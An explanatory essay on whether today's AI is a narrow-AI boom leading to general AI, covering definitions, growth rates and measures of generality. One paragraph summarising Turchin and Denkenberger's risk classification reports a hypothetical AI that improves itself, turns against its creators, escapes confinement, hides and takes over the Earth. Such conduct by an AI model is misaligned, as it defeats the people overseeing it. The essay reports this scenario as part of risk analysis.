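# Is the present a period of explosive narrow AI that precedes general AI?

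## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) can do one task or a few related tasks well, such as playing chess or finding tumours in medical scans. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Some writers describe the present as a time when narrow AI is growing explosively and general AI is still to come. That description makes three claims: that the systems now improving are narrow, that their growth is explosive, and that the growth leads to general AI. Some of these claims could be true and others false. Growth could be explosive in systems that are no longer narrow, or narrow systems could multiply for decades without leading to general AI.

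The phrase "narrow AI explosion" has no standard definition and no recognised author. Two forum posts come close to the idea. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* has a section headed "The Narrow Revolution", but it argues that narrow systems would win the work even if general AI were available, because a general system would need longer training, more checks on its behaviour and thousands of times more computing power. This is a forecast about which kind of AI will be preferred, rather than which will come first. *Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto AGI*, from early 2026, is closer because it places the present "deep in" a phase between narrow and general AI. However, it gives that phase a different name and doesn't claim that it is explosive. The phrase is best treated as a loose combination of older ideas, which need to be separated before anyone can test them.

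### Narrow and general

The clearest cases of narrow AI are machines that play games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaGo, from the Google laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the best Go players in 2016. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that Deep Blue and Watson can't play Go, and AlphaGo can't play chess or *Jeopardy!* even at a basic level. VentureBeat's *What is artificial narrow intelligence (ANI)?* notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "narrow AI" in *The Singularity Is Near* for systems that behave intelligently in specific contexts. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, give the workable criterion that narrow AI needs a new model trained for each new task.

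General AI is harder to define. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, describe it as a hypothetical stage at which a system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and note that academics don't agree on what would qualify. A system that outperformed people at nine in ten cognitive tasks would meet a definition that required "most tasks" but fail one that required "any task", perhaps for many years.

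A separate pair of terms, "specialised" and "general-purpose", describes how developers build systems and how people use them. Developers build or train a specialised system for a single domain, such as protein structure or weather. People use a general-purpose model for many unrelated tasks. The main example is the large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. According to Brookings' *The myth of the monolith*, most systems in autonomous driving and medical imaging are specialised models that are not built on a general language model. A general-purpose model need not be general AI, because it may attempt every task and do many of them badly.

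Sources disagree about whether language models are narrow. IBM, in an explainer on the types of AI, classes ChatGPT as narrow because it is limited to the single task of text-based chat. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, say the same of generative AI as a whole. By contrast, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* has a section titled "Current AI is broad, not narrow intelligence".

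This dispute is mostly about what "narrow" means rather than about facts. No one in it denies that a chatbot can write a sonnet and also find the bug in a spreadsheet formula. IBM judges breadth by the number of interfaces a system has, while Interconnects judges it by the number of tasks the system can do through them. By IBM's standard, a person who could communicate only by letter would have a narrow intelligence, which can't be right. Counting tasks is the better rule because a test could then show that a system isn't narrow.

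Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. Deep Blue, for example, had enormous skill at chess but almost no generality. A system can also have an uneven profile, often called "jagged", with very high ability at some tasks and weak ability at others that people find no harder. Such a system is hard to describe in a single word, because a critic can accurately point to the weak tasks and an enthusiast to the strong ones.

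### The three-stage picture

The claim comes from a scheme that divides AI into three stages: narrow AI, then general AI, then superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Kaplan and Haenlein's *Siri, Siri, in my hand* (2019) presents this scheme to management readers, and IBM's explainer gives much the same list. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane add a fourth stage, ultraintelligence, for an AI that can also improve its own architecture.

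The scheme is harmless enough as a way of sorting systems. Kaplan and Haenlein offer it alongside a second scheme, which sorts AI by type into analytical, human-inspired and humanised. It becomes misleading when people read the stages as a timetable. A definition of narrow AI does not show that another stage will follow, although listing it as a stage suggests that one will.

The second problem better explains why the claim sounds plausible. The scheme has only two categories below superintelligence, narrow and general, so anything that is not yet general AI has to be narrow. A writer who thinks that general AI has not arrived must then call today's language models narrow, whatever they can do. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, for example, write that generative AI remains narrow at the current evolutionary stage and that the next milestone is AGI. The first claim in the bundle can therefore be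 true merely because the scheme has no other category for chatbots.

### What "explosion" can mean

In its loosest sense, "explosive" means many more AI systems in many more products. Single-purpose tools for tasks like transcribing meetings or spotting weeds in a field could become common without getting any better. A count of systems is therefore evidence of a boom, but it has little bearing on whether general AI is on the way.

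A stronger use concerns the speed of improvement. Researchers often state this as a doubling time, which is easy to convert into yearly growth. If a quantity doubles every T months, it doubles 12/T times in a year, so

factor per year = 2^(12/T)

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post, reports METR's finding that the time horizon at 50% accuracy had been doubling every seven months, and adds that the most recent doubling took only four. Doubling every 12 months means growth of 2 times a year, while doubling every seven months means about 3.3 times and every four months means 8 times.

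Growth can be fast without accelerating. With a fixed doubling time, growth is exponential but its percentage rate is constant. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four is an acceleration, raising the yearly growth factor from 3.3 to 8. One quick doubling is weak evidence of such a fall. A rising time horizon also means that models can do longer tasks, but not necessarily more varied ones, so even very rapid growth on this measure doesn't settle whether the systems are narrow.

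The most demanding use of "explosive" is for growth that feeds on itself. This use goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea that later writers called the singularity.

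If each gain shortens the wait for the next, growth is faster than steady doubling. For example, if the first doubling took eight months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the waits would be 8, 4, 2 and 1 months and so on. Their total would never exceed 16 months, so in theory the quantity would grow without limit within that time. A real process would first run short of something, such as chips, electricity or experiments worth running. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* considers the case in which chips are scarce. It argues that once AI systems can fully automate AI research and development, software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating, even if the hardware stayed the same.

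In Good's argument, a machine that surpasses people at everything comes first and the explosion follows. The claim that a narrow AI explosion precedes general AI reverses that order. The reversal is coherent because Good's argument depends on only one of the activities in his definition, the design of machines. A system that was superb at AI research and hopeless at everything else would be enough to start the loop of machines designing better machines. It is doubtful that such a system could be narrow, since AI research takes programming, mathematics, reading other people's papers and a good deal of judgement about what to try next. Still, this is the most interesting version of the claim, because it includes a mechanism by which the narrow stage would bring about the general one.

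Writers switch between these meanings without saying so. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* uses its title phrase to mean AI surpassing humans at cognitive labour, and its wording doesn't mention a loop. The AI leaders in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mean machines beginning to speed up their own development, which is closer to Good's idea. In 2025, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane wrote that Good's explosion remained theoretical and that no architecture had shown a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. Evidence about one meaning may have no bearing on the others. For example, a chart of steady doublings would show rapid improvement but would not be evidence of a loop.

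### What "preceding" can mean

If general AI ever arrives, every earlier period will have preceded it, including the 1960s. If the claim that the present precedes general AI is only about order in time, then it is true as long as general AI eventually arrives, and it doesn't distinguish the present from any other earlier period.

The claim that narrow AI "precedes" general AI is informative only if "precedes" is meant in a predictive or causal sense. In the predictive sense, learning about the growth of narrow AI should make someone think general AI is more likely or nearer than they previously thought. In the causal sense, the growth helps bring general AI about, so without it general AI would come later or not at all. The growth could be predictive without being causal. For example, if cheaper chips sped up both narrow systems and general research, a boom in narrow AI would be a decent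 predictor of general AI even if it contributed nothing to it.

Several mechanisms could make the causal version true. One is transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If training on many narrow tasks produced skill at unfamiliar ones, narrow progress would turn into general progress by itself. AI systems could also do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. Finally, sales of narrow products could pay for attempts at general AI.

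The boom in narrow AI could also delay general AI, and people tend to overlook this when they discuss the claim. Vintage Data's *A Realistic AI Timeline* (2025), by a developer who trains language models, argues that general intelligence would need "an entirely different direction" from current work, and one that formal evaluation almost discourages. If that is right, success with specialised training keeps people working in the wrong direction.

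### Recognising a period from inside it

Historians usually name a period after it has ended. Naming one while living in it requires at least a start date, a change in rate at that date, a property that distinguishes it from neighbouring periods, and a condition that would end it.

Even the start date is disputed. Many people date the AI boom from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto AGI* dates it six months earlier, from the release of Gato, a DeepMind model that could carry out 604 different tasks. Zhang and colleagues say work on narrow AI was largely complete by 2016, just before the arrival of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and of training on raw text without human labels. Anyone who accepts that date can't also call the present a narrow AI explosion, because the narrow stage would have ended before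 the explosion began.

To show that the rate of progress changed at some date, we need the same measure before and after it. This is difficult because people rarely keep using a test once systems have mastered it.

A more serious difficulty for the claim is identifying what distinguishes the present period from earlier ones. Narrowness doesn't, because on the usual account all AI from the 1950s to at least the late 2010s was narrow. The distinction therefore has to rest on the word "explosive", and enthusiasts have said similar things about earlier booms.

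The obvious end point is the arrival of general AI, but there is no consensus on what would qualify, so two people could watch the same release and disagree about whether the period was over. *Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto AGI* predicts a sharp boundary, on the model of liquid helium, which turns into a frictionless superfluid all at once when it gets cold enough. The post also acknowledges that nobody would notice the change until after it had happened. Such a boundary would not help people judge beforehand how close they were to it.

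*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* asks whether the world is already in the middle of a rush into the singularity or in the exciting early stretch of a new technology, like the boom years of the personal computer and the web. The two look much alike from inside. Expert mood is also a poor guide because it swings. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* describes scepticism about early AGI in 2025, after which many experts suddenly began, in early 2026, to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. According to the same piece, the underlying technology only got a bit more useful every month. By August the mood had gone further, and Axios was quoting Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

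### Three readings of the present

People who talk about explosive narrow AI may have any of several pictures in mind, and three are worth keeping apart.

On the precursor reading, AI is still narrow, it is growing explosively, and this growth leads to general AI. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane take a similar view, describing today's AI as narrow and AGI as the next milestone, but they warn that their definitions are not enough to show that progress from one to the other is inevitable.

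On the boom-only reading, AI is still narrow and growing fast, but the growth does not itself lead to general AI, which may come by another route or never. A clear example is Vintage Data, which argued in mid-2025 that scaling up generalist models does not work well enough for practical use, and that most development happens in smaller models with specialised training. The premise about scaling can be tested, since general-purpose models have continued to be scaled up and measured.

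On the already-general reading, the leading models are an early or uneven form of general AI, and "narrow" misdescribes them. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They adopt a set of AGI levels from Morris and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and its 2024 rivals count as "emerging AGI", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. But the table of levels also lists the best language models under narrow AI, one level higher, for tasks such as short essays and simple coding. Writers will quote one classification or the other depending on whether they think breadth or skill matters more.

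These readings don't cover every position. Interconnects calls current AI broad and sees no sign that language models are following AlphaGo's path to abilities far beyond any human's, so it rejects "narrow" and is skeptical of "explosion". But most of the evidence is useful for deciding between these readings, and a small calculation shows how.

Suppose one model leads in ten unrelated fields. For illustration, each of the three readings starts with a probability of 1/3, and the probability of this observation is 0.2 under either reading that holds AI to be narrow and 0.8 if AI is already general in some form. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

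| | Precursor | Boom-only | Already-general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the observation on this reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Revised probability | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The already-general reading's share doubles, while the shares of the other two fall by half and remain equal. Evidence of breadth bears on whether AI is narrow, but no amount of it can distinguish the precursor reading from the boom-only reading, because those two differ only on where the growth leads.

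To separate them takes an observation that they expect to different degrees. Transfer is a candidate. Suppose that training models on one set of tasks turns out to improve them at unfamiliar tasks of another sort, and give that result a probability of 0.6 on the precursor reading, 0.2 on the boom-only reading and 0.6 on the already-general reading. Run the calculation again from where it stopped and the probabilities come to about 0.19, 0.06 and 0.75. The precursor reading is now three times as probable as the boom-only reading. (This assumes that, on any one reading, the first finding makes the second neither more nor less likely. With real evidence that is often false, since a model that leads in ten fields may do so because its training transferred.)

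The probabilities also depend on how "narrow" is defined. Someone who follows IBM in counting all text chat as a single task would not be surprised by a narrow system that leads in ten fields, as long as the work in all ten is done through text chat. That person might assign 0.8 to all three probabilities in the table's second row, in which case the observation would not change their view. If "narrow" is defined broadly enough to cover any result, no result can count as evidence for or against the claim.

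### Proposals for a stage in between

Adding a third category is the simplest way to solve the problem of having only two. Several writers have proposed one, but they disagree about what belongs in it.

*Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto AGI* calls the intermediate stage artificial expert intelligence (AXI), a term it dates to about 2018, or alternatively "expanded narrow" intelligence. The post's central distinction is between general capability and general function. Models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have general capability because they can do many things, but they lack general function, which would mean learning continually, correcting their own mistakes and coping with events outside their training.

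The post uses a supermarket as an example. The scanner handles every clean barcode, but a human cashier is still needed for irregular cases such as a crushed tomato, a missing label or an angry customer. The post proposes reserving "AGI" for a system that can do every task in every job without a person standing by. No single human could meet that standard, which seems at odds with the post's expectation that the first AGIs will in many ways be human-level.

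Zhang and colleagues propose "artificial broad intelligence" as a stage between narrow AI and AGI, covering the period of pre-trained models and large language models. They distinguish it from narrow AI by its training method. Narrow AI relied on large amounts of hand-labelled data, while broad AI learns from unlabelled data, after which a single model can take on many tasks. Even with this added stage, they find the exact position of 2024's systems hard to pinpoint, placing them somewhere between broad AI and AGI.

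They also describe a target within the broad stage, called specialised generalist intelligence. Such a system would outperform 90% of human experts in at least one specialised domain and be at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of other tasks. Expert-level skill would then spread in stages, from one domain to about 20% of typical tasks, and then to about 90%. The 20% figure comes from the 80/20 rule of thumb, not from measurement, on the theory that a fifth of all skills would handle nearly four fifths of everyday situations. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues judged that a few medical language models were approaching the first stage and that nothing had reached the later ones.

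This route starts with a model that is already broad but shallow and deepens it one field at a time, whereas in the precursor reading generality grows out of expertise in separate fields. Zhang and colleagues take this route because scaling had greatly improved the generality of language models while progress in specialised skill remained, in their view, extremely slow. If they have the order right, today's growth in expert-level skill builds on existing generality, so it is not a narrow stage that precedes a general one.

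The last scheme, from Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), relies much less on breadth. It sorts possible disasters by whether narrow AI, young AI or mature AI might cause them. Narrow AI starts with the systems of 2018, which played games and drove cars, followed by "robotic brains" with some natural language, which Turchin and Denkenberger thought could appear as early as 2024. Young AI is slightly above human level and already improving itself. It begins as a "seed", probably with help from its human creators, then turns against them, goes through a period of confinement and later hides, though some of these steps might never occur. Mature AI has taken over the Earth and may spread beyond it.

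In this scheme, young AI differs from narrow AI in that it can improve itself and is more capable than most people. Turchin and Denkenberger say explicitly that narrow AI cannot improve itself, though it might be superhuman at finding weaknesses in software or writing fraudulent emails. By that rule, a chatbot could master a hundred unrelated fields and still be narrow, as long as it took no part in making its successor. An explosion in Good's sense could not happen at the narrow level, because a system that began to improve itself would have started to leave that level.

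## How narrowness and generality are measured

Turchin and Denkenberger judge whether a system has left the narrow stage by whether it can improve itself. Most researchers who try to measure generality instead ask how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. They disagree about which tasks to include, whom to compare the system with and how to combine the results, so the same model can look general by one measure and narrow by another.

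### Depth and breadth

The best-known scheme is Google DeepMind's set of AGI levels, which Zhang and colleagues adopted. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems on a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Its examples date from 2023 or earlier.

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a computer |
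| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson, the best language models at short essays and simple coding | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
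| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The generality axis has only two positions, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. From level 2 upwards, performance is measured against adults who have the skill in question, so a model's English essays are compared only with those of people who can write English.

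Suppose a tester gives a model 20 varied tasks. It beats 95% of skilled adults at three of them, beats 60% at another five, and does about as well as an unskilled person at the other 12. Over the whole range it is an emerging AGI, because that is the highest level it reaches on most of the tasks. On its best eight tasks it is a competent narrow AI, and on its best three it is an expert one. This is why language models can appear in both columns of the grid. It also makes the grid easy to misreport. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes Morris and colleagues as placing current systems at competent narrow AI and not at any level of AGI, although their table lists ChatGPT in the general column.

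Morris and colleagues think "competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and in January 2024 they listed it as not yet achieved. In their view, a model that can write code but isn't reliably correct is broad but doesn't perform well enough.

The two axes are not fully separate, because breadth depends on the performance threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of generality as the range of tasks for which a system reaches "a target performance threshold". The model in the example covers 20 tasks at the unskilled standard, eight at the standard of the median skilled adult and three at the expert standard.

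Having only two columns is also a problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this criticism to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which proposes five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are. A two-column grid could miss growth in generality, because a system could go from ten kinds of task to a hundred and stay in the same column.

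There is also no agreed test for placing a model on the grid. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that a firm classification would need a standard set of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain tied to DeepMind, which builds some of these models. The grid works well as a vocabulary, but it can't yet be used to settle a dispute about a particular model.

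### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, a definition quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He thinks counting a system's skills measures the wrong thing. His definition accounts for three things. Priors are what the system has before it starts, such as rules a programmer wrote into it. Experience is the practice or data it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test tasks differ from anything in that experience.

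For example, two programs might reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided that nobody built the game's strategy into it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises his argument that enough training data can produce skill that does not imply any general capacity for reasoning.

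In Chollet's sense, a system that performs many tasks is still narrow if it cannot learn new ones. A bundle of ten thousand specialised programs would cover an enormous range of tasks but have no intelligence by his measure, because it could never learn another. A boom in specialised products could therefore continue indefinitely without any gain on that measure.

Language models are harder to judge because they have trained on so much text that a tester rarely knows whether a task is new to them. A model may score well on a law exam largely because it trained on thousands of similar questions. Applying Chollet's definition strictly requires measuring a model's priors and experience, but developers disclose little about either. His practical substitute, ARC, tests whether a system can learn a new skill from very little experience.

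### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The paper takes ten broad domains from the theory and gives each a weight of 10%. Each domain contains narrower abilities with smaller weights, and a system that passes everything scores 100%, the paper's threshold for AGI.

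| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

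Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points gained. Another 10 came from images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle at all in this assessment. Scores didn't change in three domains, including the storage of new long-term memories, where both models scored zero. A typical test in that domain is to repeat an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current AI is narrower overall than a well-educated person but far smarter at some specific tasks. On DeepMind's grid, by contrast, models of this kind count as general even at the lowest level. The two conclusions differ mostly because the teams set different thresholds for generality. GPT-5 scored above zero in nine of ten domains, so it is hard to call it narrow in the sense that Deep Blue was, but it got full marks in only two.

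The weights also reflect a view of what intelligence is. The two components closest to what Chollet cares about are memory storage, worth ten points, and "adaptation", worth one. Adaptation tests whether a system can work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. GPT-5 scored zero on both components, so it would look far less general on a scale that gave most of its weight to learning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth.

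Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. A model that can't store memories can reread a very long transcript of everything so far, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, and that rereading in particular fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The workarounds differ from a person's use of notebooks and libraries, which nobody counts against their intelligence, because a person can also learn and, judging by these scores, GPT-5 could not.

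The scores are limited evidence about the present. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so its 57% reflects AI as it was about a year ago. The scale also stops at 100, so it can't show explosive growth. The total roughly doubled between the two models, but it can't double again from 57. If scores rise more slowly as they near 100, that might be only because the scale ends there.

### How the choice of average changes the answer

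To get one number out of ten domains, someone has to combine them, and Hendrycks and colleagues simply add. Addition is equivalent to taking the ordinary average. The main alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes the whole product zero. Consider three imaginary systems:

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
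|---|---|---|
| Perfect in one domain, zero in nine | 10% | 0% |
| Half marks in all ten | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect in nine domains, zero in one | 90% | 0% |

The third system is nearly general by the ordinary average, but by the geometric mean it ties with the first, which might be a calculator. If the threshold for general AI were 80%, whether the third system qualified would depend only on which average was used.

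An ordinary average lets high scores offset low ones, but a system's strengths don't always make up for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the point into a measure. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

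average(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the score is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains count for more. The score becomes the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p approaches minus infinity, only the weakest domain matters. Fourati computes the score at every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's combined score |
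|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

On Fourati's measure, GPT-5 is more than three times as general as GPT-4 but less than a quarter of the way to AGI. The ordinary average puts GPT-5 past halfway, at 58% in Fourati's figures and 57% in those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16% in the table, despite its zero for memory storage, because Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth to keep the mean from collapsing to zero. The size of the floor matters a lot. With the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, a floor of one hundredth gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39%, a floor of one millionth gives 15% and a floor of one trillionth gives 4%. Fourati's combined score is therefore partly arbitrary, and its exact value of 24% deserves little weight, but the general point about imbalance stands.

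Strict averages can also produce a sudden jump. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a memory-storage score of 30% instead of zero. On the published domain scores, that change raises the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and a strict geometric mean from 0% to 54%. Someone following only the geometric mean would mistake a moderate improvement in one domain for a sudden leap halfway to general AI. A claim about an explosion therefore needs to hold under more than one kind of average.

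A blind person might well score zero for visual processing, and a strict geometric mean would then put their general intelligence at zero. That absurd result is a good reason not to use the strict version. Fourati assumes that every domain is essential, which isn't true for people. The result also depends on how finely the domains are divided, because with fine enough divisions every person and every machine has a zero somewhere. When Fourati applies an unweighted geometric mean inside the reasoning domain, GPT-5's score there drops from 70% to about 5% because of its zero for adaptation.

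As outside evidence for his figure of 24%, Fourati notes that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were between about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit. He also tried the method on later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, using 17 ordinary benchmarks in place of the ten domains. The ordinary average was again higher than the stricter ones, and models with similar averages differed sharply in how evenly they performed across the benchmarks.

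### Profiles in place of a score

DeepMind's later framework, presented in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by not averaging across domains. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

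Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each of ten faculties, ideally private tasks that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

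DeepMind's 2023 grid compared models with people who had the relevant skill, while its 2026 framework compares them with educated adults in general. Most adults can't write a computer program, so a mediocre programmer would rank low on the first standard and high on the second. A model could therefore appear to improve merely because a writer had switched frameworks.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in one or more of ten faculties has significant weaknesses, and that one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings. Most people would not meet the second standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten. These abilities tend to go together in people, so the true share is higher, but it is still less than half.

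Burnell and colleagues illustrate their framework with hypothetical systems and score no real one, so it doesn't yet show whether today's models are narrow. They report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, social cognition and learning, the faculty that Chollet puts at the centre of intelligence. They don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to score models reliably.

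They also favour testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, over testing the bare model. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the search a contortion, whereas Burnell and colleagues would at least want the human participants to be able to search too, so the same model could fail one group's test and pass the other's.

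### Whether to measure intelligence at all

Some researchers think these schemes still rely too heavily on the idea of intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, that a system should do many tasks; stability, that a fixed list of tasks captures what matters; and realism, that a real inner property called intelligence explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

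Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports. The second decides that handball and badminton are the tests that count, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds no single version of it that suits all three games. Dhar and colleagues also compare real models and find that those with higher ARC scores aren't reliably the ones that users prefer or the best at practical tasks.

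One definition of generality is a model's average performance over an environment of tasks. This avoids the word "intelligence", but someone still has to decide which tasks are in the environment and how often each one comes up. Most of the original argument was about those choices. For example, the same model might count as general if the environment is office work but narrow if it is everything people do in a day.

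Dhar and colleagues then concede that an average isn't enough, because one system might fail only the trivial tasks and another only the hardest, with the same mean. They propose to look at how success varies with difficulty. If h is difficulty and ψ(h) is the success rate at that difficulty, they calculate the spread S from

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system succeeds at, and they take 1/S as the measure of generality. The idea is that a general system should manage everything up to a certain difficulty and then fail cleanly, while a specialised one succeeds here and there.

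The formula penalises scattered success, but it can also give a much more capable system a far lower score. A system that does every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of about 0.29 and a generality of about 3.5. A second system that does every task up to difficulty 10 has a spread of about 9.1 and a generality of about 0.11. The second can do everything the first can and a great deal more, yet it gets about a thirtieth of the score. At most, the formula could be useful for comparing systems of similar ability. It also fails on the example that motivates it. If difficulties are evenly spread, a system that does only the easier half of the tasks gets the same generality score as one that does only the harder half.

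Dropping realism also has a drawback. Human intelligence tests can be short because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, so a few tasks predict the rest. If AI models showed a similar pattern, a common factor would be worth measuring, whatever it was called. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, which is a reason not to assume that they do. Without such a pattern, testers have to check each ability separately, because a good result in one domain is poor evidence about another.

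### Test scores and the requirements of general intelligence

High scores, however they are combined, may not show that a system has what general intelligence requires. Bakshi (2026) argues this in *What General Intelligence Requires*, drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He lists 23 properties that he thinks any general intelligence would need, and claims that progress on one doesn't carry over to the others. If he is right, neither a single technical advance nor scaling up present models could produce AGI by itself.

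One of his properties is symbol grounding, meaning that a system's words connect to something in the world and not just to other words. He notes that anthropologists trace human concepts to physical contact with the things that words name. A lawyer would add that an agent whose words weren't connected to a shared world couldn't serve as a witness or sign a contract.

The best evidence for Bakshi's worry comes from tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe. He cites research in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tasks in one set of these tests, and other work in which models did much worse when testers reworded such questions. A model can evidently get a good score without having the robust ability that the same score would indicate in a person. Bakshi leaves open whether the models have theory of mind.

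Morris and colleagues would reply that AGI depends on what a system can do, not on how it does it. If a machine performed every cognitive task as well as people, its symbols' lack of grounding would be an odd reason to deny that it was general. Bakshi's own method strengthens this reply, because he keeps a property on his list only if a system without it would fall short in some substantial class of domains. A missing property should therefore cause failures at particular tasks, and a wide enough set of tests would find them. He seems to accept this, since he ends with five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would prove him wrong.

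So the objection works against current tests, which Burnell and colleagues also consider inadequate, but not against testing in general. It means that someone who holds the precursor reading can't treat rising scores in mathematics or coding as progress towards general AI without also checking the abilities those tests leave out.

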